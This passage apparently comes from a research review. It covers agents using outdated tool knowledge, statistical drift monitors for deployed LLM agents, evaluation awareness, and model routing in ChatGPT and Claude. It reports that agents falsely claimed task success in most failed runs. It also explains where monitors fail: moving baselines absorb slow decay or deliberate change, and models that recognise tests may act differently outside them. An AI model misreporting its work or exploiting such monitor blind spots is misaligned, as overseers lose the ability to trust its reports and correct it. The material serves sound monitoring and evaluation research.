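Agents could always find the current documentation with a single search. Agents without earlier experience searched it before writing in every run where only the documentation gave the field names, and in 70% of runs where it gave the meaning of a number. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, did so in at most 6% of runs. They often referred to the earlier task before acting, about equally often whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that a field had disappeared from the tool's definition but kept it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

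Old documentation left in the conversation cannot fully explain this. Xu and colleagues examined 144 runs in which a field's name or the call's structure had changed. In 135 of them, the agent had completed the earlier task without looking anything up. In 61% of those 135 runs, its first write after the change still used the old field.

Agents that made an outdated call rarely recovered unless they checked the result. With complete documentation and an up-to-date tool definition, 97 runs made an outdated call and then read back what the service had stored, and 94 of them corrected the error. Of the 184 runs that made an outdated call and did not read back the stored data, 183 failed. The model Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write and succeeded in all its runs, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5%.

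An agent that keeps notes between sessions has the same problem. Xu and colleagues gave an agent tasks it could not complete without its memory, and compared its success with outdated and valid experience. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, 27 when it was in a memory file, 20 when the agent retrieved selected notes, and 30 when the agent reused a script it had written. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

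Choosing memories by relevance does not filter out stale ones, because an outdated memory can still be highly relevant to the request, as *PACMI* (2026) notes. The paper proposes tracking which memories depend on which facts. Agents can also fail to act on current information. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), this happened in 25 of 55 test episodes in which the memory system had retrieved the latest value.

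Discarding experience would also hurt performance, since valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%. Xu and colleagues cite MCPEvol-Bench, a test on 123 altered MCP servers where adding memory reduced the damage from the changes. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found a trade-off like the one in robots that store policies. When agents adapted to a growing set of tools and kept what they had learned, they retained more of their ability on earlier tasks but did worse on tasks they had not seen.

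### Remedies and their cost

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task. The table gives success with outdated experience and the average number of model calls per task. Agents with valid experience needed about three calls.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46%, 4.0 calls | 23%, 4.8 calls |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50%, 3.9 calls | Not tested |
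| System prompt tells the agent to read the documentation first | 29%, 4.0 calls | Not tested |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99%, 3.7 calls | 25%, 5.1 calls |
| Every write returns the stored result | 79%, 4.6 calls | Not tested |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91%, 6.5 calls | 69%, 10.6 calls |

Telling the agents about the calendar update barely helped, whereas disclosure in AGNI closed most of the gap. AGNI's notice stated exactly what had changed, while the calendar notice gave a date and referred the agent to the documentation.

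The position of an instruction mattered as much as its wording. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told agents to read the documentation, 98% did so in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one. Success fell below the level with no instruction, possibly because the old documentation was now in the conversation. When the same sentence was placed next to the request, every agent searched. However, when nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to process by 40%.

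Reading the documentation works only if it contains the answer, but reading back the result works even if it doesn't, because the stored event shows what happened. When the documentation is incomplete, however, the agent may have to find the right value by trial and error, which probably explains the 10.6 calls. Reading back also happens after the action, when some mistakes can no longer be undone. An agent can add missing guests to a meeting, but it cannot recall a payment or an email it has sent to the wrong person.

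Returning the stored result with every reply takes fewer resources, but the agent still has to use it. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong result and did not try again.

The provider could also make its tool reject unknown fields, which would turn a silent change into an error. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but related work suggests that errors are much easier to repair. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) added a layer that repairs faulty calls as they happen, without retraining the model. With the paper's main model, an automatic validator could detect 20 of the 22 failures on one test set and all 45 on another. A validator that treats unknown fields as errors would catch "attendees" but not a reversed priority scale, because 1 is a legal value under both versions.

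### Changes in the middle of a task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which the situation changes while they are working. In one scenario, ticket prices shift after the agent has found the cheapest flight, so it has to choose again. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 35.39% of the 227 tasks. To check whether the tasks were hard even without the changes, the researchers also tested four models on versions that left them out. All four did better on those versions and ranked in a different order.

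The failures resemble those in the other two experiments. Agents kept following the old plan after the situation had changed, misread the cause of an error (for example, by treating a regulatory ban as a technical fault), or stopped after a successful step without checking that the whole task was complete. Although these agents had no long history of success with the tool, a plan made a few steps earlier was enough to produce the same behaviour.

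Agents can also use outdated information when the update is in the text they were given. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a text in which the same item changes value several times, then asked for its current value. Of 333 errors by the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the right item. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, could usually recover the current value even when the model answered with an old one, so in those cases the model had the information but did not select it.

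The researchers then shifted the model's attention scores, which determine how much each earlier word influences the answer, towards the current value. This corrected 395 of 467 such errors in Llama-3.1-8B and left all its correct answers intact. The result is strong evidence for the cause in this model, but the method requires access to the model's internals and a separate program that already tracks which value is current.

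Larger models fail on longer histories. Given warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's 22 failures were responses that ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received a snapshot of the current state instead of the log. The logs require long chains of bookkeeping, so these errors may not come from the same attention fault. The remedy in either case is to fetch the current state from the tool instead of having the model reconstruct it.

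### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to produce training data. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately on two sets of 8,000 tasks. One set contained only ordinary tasks. The other contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 altered versions of those tasks. Neither set included the test tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) |
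|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Ordinary and altered tasks, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Adding altered tasks to ordinary training closed about a third of the gap. The version in the last row, in which the agent also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, closed 42%. Performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly.

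The model's success rate on altered tasks was about a fifth of its rate on the original tasks, both before training and after ordinary training. The wider gap in percentage points after ordinary training therefore mostly reflects a higher success rate on the original tasks, rather than harm from the training. The ratio was about half when the training data included altered tasks, and 59% with labelled actions.

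The absolute gains were much smaller on a separate, harder benchmark, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%. AGNI also generated both the training and test changes on the main set, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of change. Another training method, ECHO, raised success on altered tasks to 26.3% while training only on ordinary tasks. It also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, which may help it recognise surprises.

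Rewarding behaviour that looked right was less effective. One scheme rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after a failure it had labelled as diagnosed or under revision. The use of such labels after failures rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

Other researchers also train agents on altered environments. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) inserts unexpected tool replies into successful runs, rewrites tool names and descriptions, and adds impossible tasks that the agent should refuse. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ToolEVO, which has agents explore altered tools to learn to detect and adapt to changes. Hui and colleagues removed errors such as blind retries and missing checks from their training examples. Training with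 these examples and reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on STT-Arena from 10.57% to 27.17%, still below the scores of the best large models.

In ToolEVO, the agent learns from explicit errors, and the inserted replies also give the agent something unusual to react to. An agent trained this way could still trust a normal reply to an outdated call. To avoid the calendar failure, it would need to be trained to check results that look fine. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested whether altered environments teach an agent with outdated experience to do this.

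### Evidence on newer models

The strongest model AGNI tested was an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. *Experience Rot* tested six models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash), but no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Its agents also ran in a minimal program, without the planning and verification steps that commercial products may add. The six models differed widely, so it is risky to predict from them how a stronger model would behave.

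Evidence on newer models is better for false reports than for unannounced changes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic measures false completion claims in its reports on the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviours of GPT-5.6. OpenAI says in its announcement of the later GPT-6 Astra that the model is better at taking in new requirements partway through a task without losing the original goal. Users announce those changes, which makes them easier to handle than a calendar that changes without notice.

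### Checking the result instead of the report

In *Experience Rot*, 348 runs with complete documentation failed because of outdated experience, and in 347 of them the agent told the user that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, it did so in 405 of 438 failed runs. The agents, which were under no pressure to deceive, had received confirmation that the service had accepted the call and treated that as success.

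Agents also falsely claim success when their tools haven't changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims against the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures. In *RUIBench* (2026), which has coding agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again.

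An auditor who reads only the final message would therefore miss nearly all the failures in the calendar experiment. The log of calls and replies is better evidence, but it may not be enough. A careful reader of the log could spot a call that uses "attendees" when the definition lists "guests". But if the service had reversed its priority scale, the definition, the call and the reply would all look normal. The error would show only in the stored task, marked "Lowest" when the user asked for the highest priority, so the auditor has to compare the resulting state with the original request.

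Another language model works as a judge only if it looks at the right evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges took a confident closing message as a sign of success, as a user might. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

An auditor can also use the method of Xu and colleagues to test whether an agent's experience caused a failure. The auditor runs the same request on a test copy of the current service, with and without the agent's history, and repeats each run several times because the model's output varies. If the agent fails only with the history, the history is the likely cause. Removing the history is much easier than replacing a robot's policy, since the history is only text.

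A test has to use a history that the agent produced itself. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result, success after the change was 88%, compared with 46% when the agent had done the earlier task. Agents given the hand-written history copied its checking step along with the outdated call. An agent could therefore pass a test that uses such a history and still fail in use.

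Checking every result requires extra calls, so an operator with thousands of agents may have to check a sample of tasks and monitor the rest statistically. The sample should include tasks that appear to have gone well. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors, so the problems that agents report will not include most silent errors.

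## Statistical alarms for deployed language-model agents

An operator with too many agents to check every result can track a summary of their behaviour and raise an alarm when it moves too far from a baseline. Factories use this method, called a control chart, to detect when a machine begins to produce faulty parts. It is harder to apply to language-model agents because they produce text instead of measurements, and because an agent that learns should change its behaviour over time.

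### How a group's answers become a control chart

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted the control chart to groups of agents that exchange information. Their monitor sees only the agents' answers:

1. At every time step, it asks every agent the same fixed questions. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
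2. It measures how far apart any two sets of answers are, whether they come from two agents or from one agent at two times. It then represents each agent at each time as a point, and arranges the points so that the distances between them match the measured ones as closely as possible.
3. It summarises the group by measuring how much the whole cloud of points differs between any two time steps, and arranges the time steps along a line in the same way. The group's position on this line at time t is S(t).
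4. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S over a reference window of earlier steps, and raises an alarm if S(t) falls outside the control limits, μ − kσ and μ + kσ.

A larger k gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. If the readings follow a normal distribution and k is 3, about one reading in 370 falls outside the limits by chance.

The researchers calculated the positions after each run ended, using all the time steps at once. A live monitor would have to fix the coordinates in advance and position each new reading relative to earlier ones.

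### Agents that learn and agents that don't

Helm and colleagues tested the chart on five simulated agents built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor used 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to "What is the weather today?" does. Each agent began with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the other agents.

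In one version, the agents never replaced an answer they already had, and their accuracy on the changing facts soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. In the other version, the agents stored new answers and favored recent ones. Their accuracy on those facts stayed much higher, though it varied more. Both versions answered the permanent questions almost perfectly.

A flat control chart is no evidence that an agent's answers are still right, because the chart shows only changes in the answers. The agents that never updated would have produced a flat chart, since their position on the line settled at one point and stayed there while concept drift made their answers out of date.

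For the agents that did learn, the number of alarms depended on the choice of baseline. With a fixed baseline, taken from steps 100 to 300, the group's position later drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only adjusting to the facts. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the position stayed mostly within the limits.

### The cost of a moving baseline

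A moving baseline adjusts to decay as readily as to learning. Suppose an agent's quality score falls by 0.001 standard deviations at every step. The average of the last 200 readings lags by about 100 steps, so it stays about 0.1 standard deviations above the current score. With limits at three standard deviations, the chance that a reading falls outside them rises only from 0.27% to 0.28%. Over 3,000 steps, this produces about eight alarms, the same as with no decline. By then quality has fallen by three standard deviations, and a fixed baseline would flag about half of all readings.

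A sudden, lasting drop does trigger alarms, but they stop after 200 steps, when the window contains only readings from after the drop and the lower quality has become the monitor's baseline. An auditor who sees the alarms stop should not assume that anyone has fixed the problem. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, has the same weakness if it measures them from a moving baseline.

Helm and colleagues also prove that a moving baseline has a similar limit against deliberate slow change. They conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and still detect all deliberate slow change.

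Comparing two moving averages of different lengths helps detect ordinary decay. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that runs every four hours. It compares each run with the past seven days to catch abrupt drops, and compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow erosion. A gap of one point between the two averages triggers a warning. The midpoints of the two windows are about 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline has to reach roughly 0.6 points a week to trigger the warning. A decline of half a point a week would lower the score by two points in four weeks without triggering this check, although a separate check on the rate of bad results might catch it.

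An operator could also keep a fixed baseline and have a person reset it after confirming that a change was legitimate. This takes more work than a moving baseline, which in effect resets at every step with no recorded reason, but an auditor can check the records to see when and why each reset was made.

A fixed baseline is useful only if it comes from a healthy period, and sometimes there is none. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined long conversations in which the decline began at the first turn, so any reference period taken from them already included the decline.

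### False alarms from repeated checking

Even with a good baseline, a monitor that checks constantly has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each test has the usual 5% false-alarm rate, 14 independent tests have a better than even chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in systems where one language model judges another's output. A common alarm, which repeats a 5% test after every observation, went off on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed for continuous checking had a false-alarm rate of 3% and detected 97% of real changes on the first dataset and between 83% and 100% on the second.

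The changes in that experiment made the judge harsher or more lenient. A harsher judge makes an unchanged agent look worse, so an alarm based on a machine judge's scores should prompt a check of both the judge and the agent.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the Bonferroni correction, a standard way to make ordinary tests stricter when they are repeated, consistently reduced false alarms but also made the detectors miss more real changes.

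How an operator sets an alarm's limits can matter as much as which test it uses. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated a bank's inventory of 17 agents and compared the agents' written reasoning with approved examples. One common method sets the limits by splitting the baseline sample in half and comparing the halves. It falsely flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, because the sample sizes in calibration differed from those in live use. Calibrating the limits with the same calculation that the live monitor used eliminated these false flags.

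Alarm limits that work for one model may also fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tuned its alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM detected the planned drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule detected it in 11 conversations with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift. Operators who replace an agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate its monitor.

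### Estimating harm from a few human labels

Even well-calibrated limits don't separate harmful changes from harmless ones, such as the arrival of more young patients in the sepsis example. To find out whether a change is harmful, the operator has to measure errors, which requires correct answers, usually from people.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents PPRM, a method that combines a few human labels with many machine-generated ones. PPRM tests whether the model's average error rate since deployment has risen above its original level by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. A change that leaves the error rate within this tolerance should not cause an alarm, even if the inputs look very different.

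In an invented example, a machine judge marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, people find 20 wrong and the judge marks 14 as wrong. The judge undercounts errors by six per hundred answers in this sample, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%.

In general, the estimate is

R = h + η × (m₁ − m₀),

where h is the error rate that people find in the answers they label, m₀ is the rate that the machine finds in those same answers, and m₁ is the rate that it finds in the much larger set without human labels. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. It is 1 in the example, and at 0 only the human labels count.

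The human labels alone would give an estimate of 20% with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. If the human and machine labels disagree on eight of the 100 answers, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, about what 190 human labels would give. Inaccurate machine labels make the combined estimate noisier but do not bias it, because the human labels reveal the machine's average error. PPRM also adjusts η as it runs, giving the machine labels less weight when they have recently predicted the human labels poorly.

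### What the guarantee covers

PPRM calculates a cautious lower bound on the average error rate since deployment and a cautious upper bound on the original rate. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, so an estimate above the limit doesn't always trigger one.

If the true average never passes the limit, the probability that PPRM ever raises an alarm stays below a level the operator sets, however long it runs. CUSUM's guarantee is weaker in this respect, because it limits only the average frequency of false alarms, and one will eventually occur. Zhang and colleagues set PPRM's level at 25% in most experiments, which is high. In a question-answering test without a harmful change, PPRM's false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every step.

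The guarantee holds regardless of how good the machine judge is or how the inputs change, provided that the samples are independent and the human-labelled answers are representative of the traffic. An operator that labelled only the answers users complained about would overestimate the error rate. An agent's inputs are often not independent, and human labels may be wrong or late.

### The question-answering test

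PPRM monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several public tests. At each step, PPRM received one answer with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, the input shift was harmful because the questions included harder ones that the model could not answer correctly.

The true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised its alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only the human labels did so at about step 530. The machine labels therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. With better judges, the alarm came even earlier on average.

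| Model that supplied the machine labels | Alarm step, η fixed at 1 | Alarm step, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Adding machine labels to the human labels barely helped with the weakest judge and a fixed weight, but it cut the detection delay by about a third with GPT-4.1 and an adjusted weight. Even so, the monitored model gave about 4,000 answers between when the harder questions began and when the alarm went off.

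In a separate test, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, and the error rate passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only human labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no human labels raised no alarm during the test.

PPRM averages over the whole time since deployment, which causes part of the delay. If the error rate in the question-answering test jumped at step 200 and then stayed level, the average took 80 steps to pass the limit because it still included the 200 earlier steps, when the error rate was lower. After 2,000 such steps, the same jump would take 800 steps to push the average past the limit. PPRM is therefore slowest to react when a model suddenly fails after a long good record. It suits lasting deterioration better than emergencies, for which an operator would need a second monitor that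 averages only recent steps.

An alarm from PPRM shows that errors have increased but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. Xie lists recalibration, fallback, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses, and notes that old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after an alarm.

### A monitor of what users ask

At some companies, nobody is allowed to read users' requests, so people cannot label them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift monitors what users ask for but does not measure whether the answers are right.

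A language model inside the protected system reads each session and describes it along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, subject, tone and desired file format. Four of the dimensions, including the length of the request, don't require a language model. Only these descriptions leave the protected system. ProxyDrift counts them every day and compares their distribution with that of the developers' offline test set.

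For each dimension, it calculates

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) / (average distance after random shuffling),

and replaces negative results with 0. If the distance is 0.12 and shuffling the test set's frequencies among the categories gives 0.60 on average, the alignment is 0.8. The overall score is a weighted average that counts overlapping dimensions less.

The developers' hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of real traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set that Levit and colleagues generated from the traffic statistics scored 0.917. The low score shows that the hand-made set did not match current use, but it does not show that use had drifted. The developers built the set to cover the product's functions, so it may never have matched real traffic.

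The mismatch had made the product look better than it was. A language model scored the unchanged Excel agent 3.71 out of 5 for accuracy on the synthetic set, compared with 4.29 on the old set, and 3.44 for reliability, compared with 3.85. An auditor who used the old scores as a baseline would have set the baseline too high.

ProxyDrift would miss a model update that made answers worse while users kept asking for the same things. Levit and colleagues therefore link the descriptions to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which give some information about quality. Among 2,346 questions about Excel files, those that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting received somewhat more negative ratings than average. None of the four differences was statistically significant by the usual standard, but they led the engineers to a fault. The software had been leaving out formulas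 and other details to save space when it passed a workbook to the model. After the engineers restored them, 8 of 20 sampled failures became satisfactory answers.

### Whether models can recognise test questions

Helm and colleagues' control chart uses fixed questions. An agent might recognise them as a test and answer them differently from real requests, in which case the chart would show only how the agent behaves during tests.

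*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. Each model classified 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored best, so later models will probably do better.

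These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Models seldom mention unprompted that they might be in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the conversation as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. But a model may register that it is in a test without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal state could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined.

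Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signal associated with recognising a test changed models' safety-related behaviour. These experiments are stronger evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary use.

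### A direct check on a fixed-question monitor

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested his own monitor for this problem. One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tests whether a model declines resources or influence that its task does not require. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and compared their answers with those of copies trained only on correct advice.

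Two machine judges rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The more test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. The model's reasoning mentioned testing most often, on 75% of questions, in a condition where its behaviour did not change. These results are reassuring about accidental drift. But nearly all the questions looked like tests and Kaplan had no real user requests for comparison, so the experiment could not show how the models would answer requests that looked genuine. It also did not cover models that deliberately hide a change.

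Fixed questions can also miss a large change if the monitor tests the model with step-by-step reasoning on while the product runs it with reasoning off to save money. In the experiment, when three quarters of the training examples were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on chose the proper answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than the comparison copy, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it chose the proper answer 30.4 points less often.

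Kaplan also calculated the smallest change the questions could reliably detect. It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Changes in rare failures take far more data to detect. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version, so a chart based on 50 questions might not raise an alarm after a change of that size.

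### What recognition means for fixed questions

Comparing a model's answers over time can still detect changes even if the model always treats the monitor's questions as a test. Treating them as a test affects the answers both before and after a change, so the effect largely cancels out, as a constant bias in the judge does. But the comparison can't detect a change that affects only how the model behaves in real use.

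The comparison becomes less reliable when the operator installs a new model. If the new version is better at recognising tests and behaves more carefully in them, its scores on the fixed questions may rise while its everyday behaviour stays the same or gets worse. The problem is probably smaller for plain factual questions, where recognising a test is unlikely to change the answer, than for questions about safety.

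Rewording test questions to look more natural helps only up to a point, because a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use.

Labelling a sample of real interactions afterwards, as PPRM allows, avoids the problem because the model receives no test questions. Where privacy rules prevent this, synthetic requests modelled on real traffic are a partial substitute. When Levit and colleagues asked a separate language model to tell 100 human requests from 100 synthetic ones, it was right 54% of the time, statistically no better than guessing, and 65% of the time when given a list of typical signs of synthetic text. These were single requests, and longer agent tasks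 may be easier to recognise as synthetic. An earlier study cited by Li and colleagues found an AUROC of up to 0.95 for agent tasks, compared with 0.83 overall.

An operator that runs both kinds of monitoring can use one to check the other. If scores on the fixed questions hold steady while human labelers find more errors in real use, the questions no longer represent that use. A monitor like ProxyDrift can then help explain why. If it shows that users now ask for different things, the test set needs new questions. If users' requests have hardly changed, the auditor should check whether the test runs the model with the same settings as the product, and whether the model handles test questions differently from real ones.

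## Assistants that send each request to one of several models

When a monitor detects a change in an assistant's answers, the cause may be a change of model. Several widely used assistants contain more than one complete language model, with different skills, costs and safety limits, and a router picks one for each request. Routers inside mixture-of-experts models work on a smaller scale, choosing parts of one model for each token. MBCD, the robot algorithm, also worked on a smaller scale, switching between small policies. It switches only after it has evidence that conditions have changed, while an assistant's router usually has to choose a model before any model has answered the request.

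### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as a system of several models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and any intent the user states explicitly, for example by writing "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of both models handle further requests.

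OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and how often the answers are correct. These signals can conflict, since a user may prefer a quick answer to a slower, more accurate one. OpenAI did not publish how it weighs them, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details the company did not disclose. Because training is continuous, the same request could go to a different model a month later without any announced update.

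The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its automatic router had been out of service for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. The models themselves had not changed, but users had no easy way to tell that the broken router was partly responsible for the performance they saw.

Many users also objected to losing their choice of model. Within days, OpenAI added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto" and brought back the older GPT-4o, as The Decoder reported. Users could now hover over a button to see which model had written an answer. Altman still expected most people to want Auto.

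In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some messages in conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted to give people in distress a more careful answer. Users complained that the company was overriding a choice they had paid for and not telling them. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that routing happened message by message and that the switch was temporary. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though this helps only users who already suspect a switch.

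### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, to reasoning models. They got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI's release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gave the reason as "to maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting.

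*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) adds a third explanation. In four months, the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but it had hurt the number of daily users because people preferred faster answers to better ones. The three explanations are compatible, since reasoning costs more and takes longer. The increase also shows how much the default affects which models people use.

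It is less clear whether the December change also ended the routing of sensitive messages. Analytics Insight says it ended automatic routing for both complex and sensitive prompts, but OpenAI's note mentions only switching "for reasoning".

Paying users kept the router longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved Auto into a configuration menu as a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of its release note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). TechRadar objected in *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* that users might not realise that different prompts could go to different models. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT could still switch to Thinking in June 2026 when a user had selected Instant.

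By 31 October 2026, most users chose for themselves how much the model should think. The table summarises the arrangements described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Who decides on extra thinking | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user, by selecting "Think" | GPT-5.6 Luna, with or without Think |
| Plus and Pro, on the web | The user, with a slider | GPT-6 Sol at every level up to Extra High; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level |
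| Business | The user, or ChatGPT if a setting allows it to add thinking to Instant | GPT-6 Sol up to Extra High; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level |

The available models and levels also depend on the user's plan, and OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-6 to some paying users. Free users had lost access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, although the company told The Decoder that Luna was better than the previous free default (*OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*).

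In 2025, OpenAI planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into one. Running four thinking levels on one model, GPT-6 Sol, comes close to that. An auditor still has to record the thinking level because, as Kaplan's experiment showed, turning reasoning on or off can greatly change a model's behaviour.

ChatGPT still changes models for reasons unrelated to the question. When subscribers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the medium level. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model. OpenAI warns business customers that the model behind the "Instant" label can change as newer models roll out. A log that records only the label would miss some of these model changes.

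### Claude Fable 5's switch to a weaker model

GPT-5's router usually switched to a stronger model for hard questions, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, switched to a weaker one when a question looked dangerous. Fable 5 was unusually capable at hacking and biology, so Anthropic checked requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect possible misuse. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (copying the model's abilities by training on its answers).

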